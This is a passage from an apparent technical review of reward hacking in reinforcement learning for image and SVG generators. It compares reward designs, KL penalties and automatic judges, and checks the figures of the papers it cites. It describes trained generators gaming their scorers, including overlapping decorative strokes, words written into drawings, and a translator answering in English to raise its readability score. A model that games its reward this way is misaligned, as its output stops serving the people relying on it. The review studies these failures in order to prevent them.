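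$$\min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x+\epsilon) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right).$$

The program moves the picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest, then scores the result. Suppose one picture scores 0.35 but drops to 0.20 after this step, while another drops only from 0.32 to 0.31. The first picture has the higher ordinary reward, but the second has the higher flattened reward because its score doesn't depend on a fragile pattern. Kim and Sim also apply this idea to the generator's weights and find that doing both works best. The reward model needs no retraining, unlike the attack-resistant CLIP models of Croce and colleagues.

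They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS with several methods that backpropagate through the reward. Flattening the reward had the largest effect on AlignProp. On the HPS test prompts, ordinary training lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21 while raising HPS from 23.57 to 24.93. With the flattened reward, PickScore rose to 21.53 and HPS to 32.02. Flattening therefore improved the training score as well, so a steep reward can be hard to maximise as well as easy to exploit. The gain was often small with other methods, such as DRTune, where PickScore went from 21.91 to 21.92.

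To support the explanation, Kim and Sim tracked how steep HPS was around the generated pictures during a training run. Steepness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. But quantities that drift during training often correlate, so the better evidence is that flattening the reward helped. Flattening requires the reward's gradient, so it cannot be used with a text-only judge or with SVG models trained through an ordinary renderer.

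Directional decoupling changes the direction of the reward instead of its steepness. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the HPS score of a glossy picture, and Chen, Hu and colleagues use this drop to counter preference mode collapse. They keep HPS frozen, learn a correction in its feature space, and apply it whenever they compute the reward. Because HPS compares the features of a picture with those of its prompt, a suitable shift can remove the bonus for gloss on every prompt at once.

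In the human test of varied tones, the untrained model and the two ordinary GRPO models together received 44.7% of the choices, and the corrected model and one other received the remaining 55.3%. The correction targets a bias that HPS has at the start of training. If the generator then learned to exploit a different bias, the same correction would not help.

### A separate target for each prompt

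*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to the use of one target score for all prompts, even though some prompts allow much higher scores than others. If a good picture for one prompt can score at most 0.75, a model trained to reach 0.95 on it can do so only by exploiting flaws in the scorer.

The argument against losses of the form $C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$, where $C$ is a constant shared by all prompts, needs an adjustment. The constant does not affect the gradient, so the problem is more likely that such a loss rewards higher scores without limit.

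Their method does give training a stopping point. For each prompt, the generator makes a set of candidate pictures, and several reward models score them. The program keeps the candidates on the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Suppose three pictures have CLIP and HPS scores of (0.30, 0.26), (0.28, 0.29) and (0.27, 0.25). The first two are on the frontier because the first has the highest CLIP score and the second has the highest HPS score. The third is not, because the other two beat it on both scores.

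Training then moves the scores of weaker pictures towards the frontier. Optimal transport matches pictures to targets by minimising the total squared distance between their scores. It has to spread the pictures over the whole frontier, so they can't all move towards the same compromise between scores. The pull on a picture weakens as its scores approach the target and stops when they reach it. The targets are scores that the generator has already reached for that prompt.

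Ba and colleagues treat reward models differently according to how well they predict human choices. On their preference data, CLIP was right 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, and two stronger models about 88%. Frontiers computed before training guide the weaker scorers. During training, GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The stronger models can then set new frontiers from the images generated during training.

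Averages can hide reward hacking, so the paper measures the share of the method's pictures that beat the baseline on every reward at once. With two rewards the share was 48.0%, which the paper reports as an 11% improvement on strong competitors. People preferred the method's pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, but with four rewards only 17.1% of the pictures beat the baseline on all of them.

### Scoring a set of pictures

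Because scores for single pictures miss a loss of variety, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, reward a whole set, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the averages and the spread of a neural network's features in generated and real pictures. With only one feature it would be

$$(\mu_{\mathrm{gen}} - \mu_{\mathrm{real}})^2 + (\sigma_{\mathrm{gen}} - \sigma_{\mathrm{real}})^2,$$

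where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A generator that always made the same perfectly average picture would have the right mean but no spread, and its distance would be $\sigma_{\mathrm{real}}^2$.

Computing FID normally takes about 50,000 images, far too many to use for each reward. Li and colleagues keep a set of 5,000 generated images and replace 50 of them with new ones of the same classes. The reward for those 50 is the negative FID of the altered set. They rebuild the whole set every ten steps so that it stays close to the generator's current output. All 50 images share one reward, so a bad image in a good batch gets the same credit as the rest.

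The first test used SiT, which generates pictures of a named class such as a breed of dog. Training it with FID as the reward lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77 (lower is better). Training the same model on ImageReward, one picture at a time, raised FID to 34.26, and the pictures lost their variety and acquired strange rainbow patterns. This comparison favours the new method, because FID was its reward as well as the main measure for both runs. However, a similar distance based on DINO features also fell, from 230.4 to 164.9, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to FID's own network.

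SiT improved steadily under the random sampling that GRPO needs, but stalled under the faster deterministic sampling that most people use. For EDM2, another class-based generator, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the sampling unchanged and using reinforcement learning only to choose the weights for averaging eight checkpoints from the original training. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for a larger one. These gains are small, but the baselines already used weights from an extensive search.

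The approach also requires a collection of real pictures that shows the variety its outputs should have. ImageNet, which is used here, provides that for its classes, but nothing comparable exists for an arbitrary prompt, such as a fire hydrant in the Rococo style.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the most common restraint on the optimiser, and researchers disagree about whether to use it. Liu and colleagues rely on it in Flow-GRPO, where leaving it out reduced image quality in one experiment and variety in another. Rodriguez and colleagues dropped it from their SVG training because the reward rose further without it, and Ran and colleagues also omit it in *RULER*.

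The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. Removing a constraint should let the reward rise whether or not the outputs improve, so the observation by Rodriguez and colleagues doesn't settle the matter. Their models also improved on measures outside the reward, which shows that an SVG model can train well without the penalty, but not that it trains better without it. Liu and colleagues looked at quality outside the reward, which is the more relevant test.

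The starting models differ too. Stable Diffusion 3.5 already makes attractive and varied pictures, and the penalty protects those qualities, which a reward for counting objects does not measure. A supervised SVG model misplaces shapes and falls into loops, so staying close to it has less value. In image-to-SVG, the target picture also limits which outputs can score highly. Run length may matter as well, since 500 steps might be too few for a slow decline to show.

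The target picture can't explain *RULER*, which works from prompts alone. Its rubric covers six qualities, so the reward leaves less for a penalty to protect. But under the stricter rubric the model began writing words from the prompt into its drawings, and a KL penalty might not have prevented that. If the starting model shows some behaviour with probability $p$, a policy that always shows it and is otherwise unchanged has a divergence of only

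$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

If a trick appears in 2% of the starting model's drawings, a policy that always uses it has a divergence of 3.9. A policy that improves the placement of shapes by adjusting 1,000 coordinate tokens, each adding 0.02, has a divergence of 20. Because the penalty measures how unusual a change is rather than how harmful it is, it is most useful against pictures that the starting model would almost never make and least useful against an easy trick.

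The strength of the penalty also makes a large difference. When Mao and colleagues added one to Flow-GRPO, training raised PickScore from 21.70 to only 21.84, compared with 22.82 without the penalty, so seven eighths of the gain was lost. For text reading, two thirds of the gain remained. They also found the pictures worse with the penalty. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had reached the same GenEval accuracy with a penalty as without one, so a well-chosen penalty need not lower the score much.

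Newer methods adjust the restraint during training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) varies the strength of the penalty with the reward, to allow fast learning early and limit exploitation later. It reports less reward hacking on preference scores not used in training. Ma and colleagues found that a few pictures far from the starting model could dominate an update even with a KL penalty. They discard any picture whose divergence is more than two standard deviations above the batch average. With this change, the score-only training that had collapsed after about 450 steps ran for 800, and its UniGenBench score rose from 64.75 to 65.49.

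## Whether combined and rubric rewards stop the gaming

The best evidence on this question comes from experiments that change only the reward and keep the model and training method fixed. Two SVG projects have run a full set of these experiments. Nearly every reward worked when there was a target image, but when there was only a prompt, a combined reward led to some of the clearest gaming yet documented.

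### Seven rewards with a target image

Rodriguez and colleagues ran 800 steps of reinforcement learning on their supervised 3-billion-parameter model under each of seven image-to-SVG rewards. Lower MSE and LPIPS scores are better.

| Reward | MSE | LPIPS | DINO | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 7.48 | 17.44 | 92.60 | 78.40 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 10.90 | 95.85 | 88.25 |
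| Pixel edges | 4.60 | 10.95 | 95.60 | 88.30 |
| Pixels + pixel edges | 4.50 | 10.95 | 95.65 | 88.25 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 11.30 | 95.90 | 87.90 |
| DreamSim on edges | 4.85 | 11.35 | 96.00 | 87.90 |
| DreamSim on edges + pixel edges + length | 4.75 | 10.80 | 96.00 | 88.30 |
| All terms | 4.55 | 10.75 | 96.00 | 88.45 |

Using any of these rewards mattered far more than which one was used. The least effective reward lowered LPIPS by 6.09, and the most effective lowered it by only 0.60 more. For MSE, the smallest reduction was 2.58, and the largest was only 0.40 greater.

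Rodriguez and colleagues prefer the full sum, which has the best SSIM and LPIPS, ties with two other rewards on DINO similarity, and comes second on MSE. But its lead in LPIPS is only 0.05. Every LPIPS score after reinforcement learning is a multiple of 0.05, so this is probably the smallest lead the reported scores could show.

The paper gives no error bars, but two of its tables give a rough idea of how much results vary. Both report its 7-billion-parameter model after what looks like the same training, but the MSE is 4.01 in one and 4.42 in the other, and the LPIPS is 9.74 and 10.41. Those gaps are as large as the whole spread among the seven rewards. The project page of Rodriguez and colleagues lists a third MSE for this model, 1.03, without explaining the difference.

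All four runs that used DreamSim ended with higher DINO similarity than the three that didn't. This probably isn't chance, because DreamSim includes DINO features. The best MSE came from pixel rewards. Each reward seems to help slightly more on the measure most similar to it.

The better arguments for the full sum are its faster learning, shown in the training curves, and its length term, which should keep the code short, although the table omits code length. The ablation provides little evidence about gaming. None of the seven rewards shows any sign of it, though best-checkpoint scores could hide a late decline.

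### Four rewards with only a prompt

Ran and colleagues made the corresponding comparison for text-to-SVG. They trained Qwen3-8B, a general language model, with the same GRPO settings in each run and changed only the reward. One run used a weighted sum of the CLIP, Aesthetic and HPS scores. Another used a universal rubric, with the same six criteria for every prompt, and a third used the rubrics that Claude had written for each prompt. The rubric grade in the table comes from GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training.

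| Prompts | Reward | CLIP | Aesthetic | HPS | Rubric grade | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrations | None | 0.244 | 4.309 | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.4k |
| Illustrations | CLIP + Aesthetic + HPS | 0.196 | 6.697 | 0.235 | 0.464 | 0.7k |
| Illustrations | Universal rubric | 0.244 | 4.813 | 0.241 | 0.660 | 0.7k |
| Illustrations | Rubric per prompt | 0.249 | 4.859 | 0.246 | 0.693 | 2.0k |
| Icons | None | 0.266 | 4.424 | 0.234 | 0.395 | 0.3k |
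| Icons | CLIP + Aesthetic + HPS | 0.232 | 6.210 | 0.239 | 0.262 | 6.3k |
| Icons | Universal rubric | 0.266 | 4.793 | 0.244 | 0.591 | 0.3k |
| Icons | Rubric per prompt | 0.269 | 4.873 | 0.247 | 0.683 | 0.7k |

The combined reward raised the Aesthetic Score far above 5.119, the highest any other system in the paper reached. The CLIP score fell on both sets of prompts even though it was part of the reward, and HPS hardly changed.

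The damage was worst on icons, where the rubric grade fell well below that of the untrained model. Ran and colleagues found dense overlapping strokes and repeated decorative paths in the icons. At test time, the average icon file grew to about 6,300 tokens, longer than any the model could have finished in training, which cut off every answer at 4,096.

On illustrations, the rubric grade rose from 0.432 to 0.464. The untrained model averaged 0.440 over five repeated tests, with a standard deviation of 0.011, so the improvement is small and could be partly chance. Perhaps extra decoration harms illustrations less than it harms icons. Even so, the Aesthetic Score rose by 2.4 points while the rubric grade improved only slightly, which fits the broad definition of reward hacking.

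Both rubrics did much better. The per-prompt rubric beat the universal one by 0.033 on illustrations and 0.092 on icons. Its lead on icons may be closer to 0.07, because its icon grade averaged 0.662 over five repeated tests, lower than the 0.683 used to calculate that lead.

The main measure favours the rubric runs because GPT-5-mini grades the same six qualities that the rubrics reward. The universal-rubric run trained on the test's own criteria, and only the judge was different. The model trained on the combined score received no direct reward for clean outlines or a balanced composition.

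Two results are harder to explain this way. Both rubric runs finished with higher CLIP and HPS scores than the combined-reward run, even though CLIP and HPS were two of the three terms in that run's reward. The per-prompt rubric also beat the universal rubric on a test that should have suited the universal one better.

Human raters preferred the drawings of the model trained with a rubric per prompt to those of the untrained model in 122 of 150 cases and chose the untrained model's in 14. The study left out the combined-score and universal-rubric models, so raters did not compare the reward designs. They were almost evenly split between the rubric-trained model, with 73 choices, and VectorFusion, with 64, even though VectorFusion's rubric grades were clearly lower, at 0.611 on illustrations and 0.510 on icons. The rubric grade may therefore exaggerate the lead of a model trained on rubrics.

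### Why the aesthetic term won

Ran and colleagues do not give the weights in their combined score or say whether they put its terms on a common scale. The published results still allow an estimate of how the model profited. On illustrations, the change in the reward was

$$\Delta R = 2.388\,w_{\mathrm{aes}} - 0.048\,w_{\mathrm{clip}} + 0.002\,w_{\mathrm{hps}}.$$

With equal weights on the raw scores, the total rises by 2.34, and the loss in CLIP cancels only 2% of the aesthetic gain. CLIP would need about 50 times the weight of the Aesthetic Score to stop the total from rising. The figure for icons is slightly higher.

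Putting the scores on a common scale might not have stopped the gaming. Across the nine systems in the paper's main comparison, CLIP scores on illustrations span 0.098 and Aesthetic Scores span 0.810. Dividing each score by its span gives an aesthetic gain of 2.9 and a CLIP loss of 0.5, so the model still gains much more than it loses.

As in RLRF's weighted sum, a term that varies more within a group has more influence on training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between each term and the advantage. For a reward with just a CLIP term and an aesthetic term, their result becomes

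$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_{\mathrm{clip}}, A) = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{clip}} + \rho\,\sigma_{\mathrm{aes}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{clip}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{aes}}$ are the standard deviations of the weighted terms, $\rho$ is the correlation between them and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their sum. Suppose the CLIP term has a standard deviation of 0.02, the aesthetic term has one of 0.30, and the two have a slight negative correlation of −0.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.998 with the aesthetic term and −0.03 with the CLIP term. Training now tends to lower CLIP, although the reward gives it a positive weight. This could explain the falling CLIP scores in the table, but Ran and colleagues don't report the spreads needed to check.

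The remedy proposed by Ichihara and colleagues is to standardise each term within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{R_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_k)}.$$

In the same example, both terms now have a correlation of 0.67 with the advantage.

They tested this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese. A judge not used in training preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's in 35.6% of comparisons. When the rewards were standardised separately, the figure was 68.8%.

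The experiments did not include images. Standardising also gives a reward term full influence when its differences within a group are mostly noise, and it doesn't correct a scorer that gives the wrong pictures higher scores.

A pass-or-fail check can cause a different scaling problem, as Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes. Suppose seven paintings score from 0.70 to 0.76 in steps of 0.01, and an eighth fails the check and scores 0. After standardising, the best and worst of the seven differ in advantage by only 0.25, compared with 3.0 if the failed painting is left out. The developer therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

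A six-criterion rubric avoids the worst of the scaling problem because each grade lies between 0 and 1. In the rubrics of Ran and colleagues, no criterion can add more than 5/29, or 0.17, to the reward, so a model can't make up for five poor grades by raising the sixth without limit. Their comparison therefore changed both the kind of scorer and the way it combined the scores. They don't report a run with standardised CLIP, Aesthetic and HPS terms, which would show how much each change contributed.

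Results from other projects suggest that how the rewards are scaled and weighted matters. Xu and colleagues put their rules and their judge on the same scale from −1 to 1, and experts preferred the combination to either part alone. A common scale isn't enough, though, since the stricter Rubric-S had one and its model still learned to write words into its drawings. Feng and colleagues also argue that weights set by hand may work for some prompts and fail for others.

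### What a target image adds

When no target exists, the weights in a combined reward help determine which picture is best. A small example is the watercolour project, in which a model writes JavaScript that paints a hibiscus. Its reward combines HPSv3 with a judge that compares each painting with references the developer had rated by hand. One of three runs weighted the judge at 0.60 and HPSv3 at 0.30, another swapped those weights, and the third set the judge to 0 and HPSv3 to 0.90.

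With HPSv3 alone, bad paintings became rarer but the good ones hardly improved. In both runs with the judge, the painted share of the canvas roughly doubled. The three models also painted in visibly different styles, and the developer found the HPSv3-only paintings the most uniform in colour. Hugging Face reports one run per setting and no blind ratings, so the preference for one style over another is the developer's own judgement.

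A target image changes the problem, because pixel similarity, edge similarity and DreamSim all give their highest score to the target itself. If no picture $x$ can beat the target $x^*$ on any term, then for any positive weights

$$\sum_k w_k R_k(x) \le \sum_k w_k R_k(x^*).$$

The weights still affect how fast the model learns and which imperfect copies score best, but a perfect copy is always optimal. No single picture is optimal for both CLIP and the Aesthetic Score. This difference would explain why seven different rewards gave Rodriguez and colleagues nearly the same result, while the combined score of Ran and colleagues failed so badly. It also fits the main exception in RLRF, the length term, which Rodriguez and colleagues blamed for some collapses and which is not highest when the output matches the reference.

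Even when a target exists, the argument describes only the best possible picture, not how a model learns to draw it. Yan and colleagues' summed reward also had a target, but their model learned to leave the canvas nearly empty because it could not yet draw reliably.

A scorer may also fail to distinguish the target from a faulty copy. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) show a chart whose DINO similarity to its target is above 0.99, despite errors in the colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to turn images into code, using DINO similarity as the reward. The model's average score on a separate chart benchmark rose from 69.6 to 76.1, but training with the same kind of reward left the model worse at tables than before reinforcement learning.

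The table result makes sense, because one wrong digit can change a table's meaning without changing its general look. Liu and colleagues replaced DINO with a model trained to list the differences between two images and grade their severity, which raised the chart score to 78.0 and improved results on tables. They also take the early levelling-off of the DINO reward as a sign of gaming, but this is weaker evidence, since a score that isn't being gamed also levels off as it nears its maximum.

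*Reliable Reasoning in SVG-LLMs via Multi-Task Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the target explanation directly. In its text-to-SVG task, the model receives only a description, but the reward compares its drawing with a reference picture. The reward terms are DINO similarity, a version of CLIP for long descriptions, and code length. A file that fails to render gets no reward. Lower FID is better, and the two match scores are CLIP similarities to the text and to the reference picture.

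| Weights (DINO : CLIP : length) | FID | Match to text | Match to reference | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 18.15 | 23.66 | 77.96 | 1,100 |
| 1 : 0 : 0 | 12.44 | 24.57 | 80.90 | 606 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 11.83 | 25.44 | 82.07 | 701 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 12.58 | 24.62 | 80.85 | 333 |
| 5 : 3 : 1 | 11.64 | 24.65 | 81.34 | 428 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 11.58 | 25.94 | 82.29 | 346 |

Every version improved on supervised training, and none collapsed. The printed weights are slightly misleading because the reward halves the DINO similarity, to fit it between 0 and 1, but not the CLIP similarity. At 2 : 1 : 1, the same change in either similarity therefore has the same effect on the total. The match to the text was lower at 5 : 3 : 1 than at 2 : 1 : 1, even though CLIP has a larger share of the printed weight (a third rather than a quarter). Either the terms interact, or scores vary by a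 point or so between runs.

These results are consistent with the idea that a target protects a combined reward from gaming, but they don't establish it. Wang and colleagues never trained without the reference picture, and their reward had no aesthetic term. Their model had also learned from example SVG files and was training on image-to-SVG at the same time. RLRF and RULER are also hard to compare because they used different starting models, different scores and different forms of GRPO. Hong and colleagues got steadier results without a target image by adding Grounding DINO to HPS.

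### A fair test of the explanation

Chen and colleagues' reward offers a template for testing the effect of an image term, because that term can be removed while everything else stays the same. Their comparison found little difference with and without it, but their text-image score already worked well alone, so there was no failure for a target to prevent.

A fair test should start with a reward that fails, such as the sum of CLIP, Aesthetic and HPS scores used by Ran and colleagues. Their prompts come from a dataset that pairs each description with an SVG file, which can serve as the reference picture. The model would see only the prompt in every run. One group of runs would keep the reward unchanged, and a second would add a score for similarity to the reference. Any added term dilutes the aesthetic score, so a control group would add another prompt-only score with the same weight and spread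 as the similarity score.

Each group would need several weightings and repeated runs, continued well past the point where quality peaks. People should compare the drawings without knowing which reward produced them, since an automatic similarity score would favour the runs trained on the reference. If the explanation is right, changing the weights should alter the drawings much less in the runs with a reference than in the others. If the control runs do just as well, the original failure happened because the aesthetic term dominated the reward, and a target image was not essential.

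## How far the automatic evaluations can be trusted

Few of these projects asked people to judge the trained model's pictures, so most of the reported gains are in automatic scores. The value of these gains depends on how well the scores agree with human judgments and how closely the scores resemble the training reward.

### Agreement with human ratings

Before training with rubrics, Ran and colleagues checked how well different scores match human judgement of vector drawings. For 300 prompts, half for icons and half for illustrations, they collected one drawing each from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.6. Ten annotators rated the 900 drawings from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had made them. Three validators then reviewed the ratings and replaced any they found unreasonable.

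A rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the drawings in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.79 for a rubric grade from GPT-5-mini, 0.61 for the Aesthetic Score and 0.55 for the CLIP score. Ran and colleagues also compared drawings made for the same prompt. If a score orders $C$ pairs as people did and $D$ pairs the other way, their measure is

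$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

which leaves out ties. The values were 0.76, 0.55 and 0.53, so the rubric grade ordered 88% of the decided pairs correctly, the Aesthetic Score 77% and CLIP 76%.

The rubric grade is clearly the best of the three, but the test was fairly easy. Claude draws much better than an 8-billion-parameter model, so a score that only separates strong models from weak ones can still do well. Each drawing also has only one final rating, so we can't tell how often two people would agree. The study tested GPT-5-mini with one rubric for all prompts, whereas the training reward came from a smaller judge with per-prompt rubrics. Nobody compared that reward directly with human ratings.

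Zini, Frigieri and colleagues (2025), in *SVGauge*, found much weaker agreement. They asked 40 people how well drawings by eight language models matched their prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5, and collected 2,461 ratings. They then built a score that needs a reference drawing,

$$0.6\,S_I + 0.4\,S_T,$$

where $S_I$ is the similarity between the SigLIP features of the drawing and those of the reference, after an adjustment that fits the features to vector images. For $S_T$, another model writes a caption for the drawing, and a program compares the caption with the prompt. On the 461 ratings held back for testing, the rank correlation with people was 0.48, against 0.38 for CLIP and 0.35 for DINO similarity. Without the reference drawing it fell to 0.37, slightly below CLIP.

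When Zini and colleagues average the scores for each model, the correlation with human ratings rises to 0.91 for their score and 0.81 for CLIP, because errors on single drawings largely cancel. (The printed averages would give a CLIP correlation of only about 0.2, because GPT-4o, the model people rated highest, has the lowest CLIP score of the eight. The table probably has GPT-4o's CLIP and DINO values swapped.) These averages can justify a ranking of models, but reinforcement learning depends on the scores of single drawings, where the agreement was much lower.

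The choice of judge mattered a great deal in *VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for several SVG tasks. The study compared the ratings of seven vision-language judges with about 674 ratings, from 0 to 5, by 17 engineers and design experts. The experts rated outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o, along with the original human-made graphics. Including the originals distorts the published average correlations. For sketches, Gemini 3 Pro gave the originals an average rating of 5.00, so it must have given every one of them a 5. The correlation is therefore undefined, but the table lists it as 1.00, which raises the average. For text-to-SVG, the originals lower the average. The last column below leaves them out.

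| Task | Judge | Published average correlation | Average over the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch to SVG | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Editing an SVG | GPT-5.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Text to SVG | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Text to SVG | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The first three rows show the best judge for each task, and the last shows the worst judge for text-to-SVG. If the ratings were spread evenly, each combination of task and source had only about 42. A correlation of 0.55 measured on 42 drawings could easily reflect a true value anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. On the sketch task, however, all seven judges ranked the three models in the same order as the experts. Gemini 3 Pro also did not favour its own sketches. It rated them 3.49 on average, and the experts rated them 3.63.

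*SVGEval* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines which faults the judges miss. Several annotators rated each of 500 drawings from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, match to the prompt, placement of the parts and soundness of the shapes, and experts settled disagreements. Of the 12 general models tested as judges, Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the human ratings, with an average error of 0.71 points. The selection of drawings aimed for a roughly equal number of each rating. If the ratings were exactly balanced, a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2, and three of the 12 models did no better. The judges' errors were largest on placement and shapes, both important in vector graphics.

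Wang and colleagues then trained their own judge, which reduced the error to 0.58. The error rose only slightly, to 0.62, without the code, but rose to 0.96 without the picture. Wang and colleagues don't describe how they kept the judge's training drawings separate from the 500 test drawings, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

Their second measure seems to be mislabelled. They define it as the share of ratings within one point of the human rating, and report 72% for their judge. If the other 28% were wrong by two points or more, they alone would produce an average error of at least 0.56, which leaves room for almost no errors of exactly one point. The numbers fit much better if a one-point error counts as half right.

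### Pairs with a visible defect

A correlation over many kinds of drawing doesn't show whether a score is sensitive to a particular fault. Hong and colleagues tested this for malformed objects with 202 pairs of generated images. Each pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged one image sound and the other malformed. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the sound image. The first percentage counts a tie as half a success, and the second excludes ties.

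| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% | 40% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% | 78% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% | 74% |
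| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% | 78% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% | 81% |

Choosing at random in each of 202 pairs would usually pick the well-formed image between 43% and 57% of the time. HPS and DeQA are within that range. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, another automatic measure of image quality, are below it, which means they gave the malformed image the higher score slightly more often. Training on either could make malformed images more common.

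Grounding DINO and ORM also have low accuracy, but for a different reason. They gave both images the same score in over 70% of pairs, and were right about three quarters of the time when they did prefer one. With so many ties, these scorers would mostly leave malformed objects alone in training. HPS nearly always prefers one image, and here its preference was close to random. (In all four pairs that Hong and colleagues print as examples, HPS prefers the malformed image, which makes it look worse than it was on the full set.)

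The 80% for ArtifactReward may be inflated. Hong and colleagues tuned its instruction on roughly 200 images and don't describe a separate test set. They also don't say whether the 202 pairs include any of those images. If the pairs do, ArtifactReward had an advantage over the other scorers.

Tuning probably gave ArtifactReward only a small advantage, because it changed a few sentences of instructions and not the network itself. Choosing the best of many instructions on the same images inflates the result, but even an inflation of six points, about two standard errors, would leave ArtifactReward at 74%, ahead of ImageReward's 68%. The realism gains after training with ArtifactReward were also measured on separate benchmarks. Testing the final instruction on new pairs would show, with little effort, how much the result was inflated.

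Preference models can also misjudge good images. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) reports that preference models built on CLIP and BLIP give unduly low scores to images with rich detail. Both networks were trained to match images with captions, so detail that the prompt doesn't mention may lower the score. A policy trained on such a score would be rewarded for leaving detail out, even where people would like it.

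### Why agreement may not survive training

Even a high correlation with human ratings says little about how a score will behave as a reward. One reason is that the drawings in a GRPO group are much more alike than those in a rating study. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an unrelated error, and let $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviations of the two. The correlation between score and quality is then

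$$\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

The study by Ran and colleagues probably overstates how well the rubric grade would rank the rollouts of a single policy, because it compared three models of very different ability. A correlation of 0.79 means that the error in the grade varies about 0.78 times as much as the quality. If eight drawings by one model for one prompt varied only a third as much in quality, and the error stayed the same, the correlation would drop to about 0.39.

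If the errors were random, a lower correlation would mostly slow the learning down. Rare, systematic errors are more dangerous, and a rating study can hardly detect them. With 900 drawings, moving one from the bottom of the human ranking to the top of the automatic one lowers the rank correlation by at most

$$\frac{6 \times 899^2}{900\,(900^2-1)} \approx 0.007.$$

So the correlation would still be about 0.79 even if the sample included the worst possible exploit. A policy that samples thousands of drawings is likely to come across the same exploit, and training then makes it more common, possibly until it appears in every drawing.

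The Aesthetic Score, for example, correlated with human judgments better than CLIP did, but it was the score that the model exploited when Ran and colleagues trained on CLIP, Aesthetic and HPS scores together. The correlation was measured on drawings by models that had not been trained to raise the Aesthetic Score, so it could not show that such training would produce overlapping strokes. Ding and colleagues had encountered the same problem in image restoration.

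A better test would have people rate drawings from several stages of a training run that optimizes the score. If the correlation between their ratings and the score stays steady as the score rises, the score is probably safe to use for a run of that length. A falling correlation would be an early sign of reward hacking, even if the average drawing is still improving.

### What people thought of the rubric-trained model

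Ran and colleagues did have people evaluate their final trained model. For 150 prompts, they paired a drawing by this rubric-trained model with one by each of five other systems. Three evaluators shared the 750 pairs, so only one person judged each pair. The evaluators saw the prompt and the two drawings, which were in random order and without system names, and could declare a tie. OmniSVG and JanusCoder are language models specialised in SVG and visual code. The last two columns give GPT-5-mini's grades for the other systems' drawings. The rubric-trained model received 0.693 for illustrations and 0.683 for icons.

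| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins among decided pairs | Opponent's grade, illustrations | Opponent's grade, icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorFusion | 73 | 13 | 64 | 53.3% | 0.611 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84 | 23 | 43 | 66.1% | 0.651 | 0.681 |
| OmniSVG | 93 | 11 | 46 | 66.9% | 0.288 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-8B | 122 | 14 | 14 | 89.7% | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| JanusCoder | 139 | 6 | 5 | 96.5% | 0.390 | 0.384 |

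The result against Qwen3-8B, the model from which training started, is strong evidence that the training improved the drawings. The result against VectorFusion is not evidence of a difference. With 137 decided pairs, 53.3% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 62%. Ran and colleagues describe it as a win rate above 50%, which is true but suggests more than the data can support. (Their model does have a large practical advantage, since VectorFusion takes about 72 minutes per drawing.)

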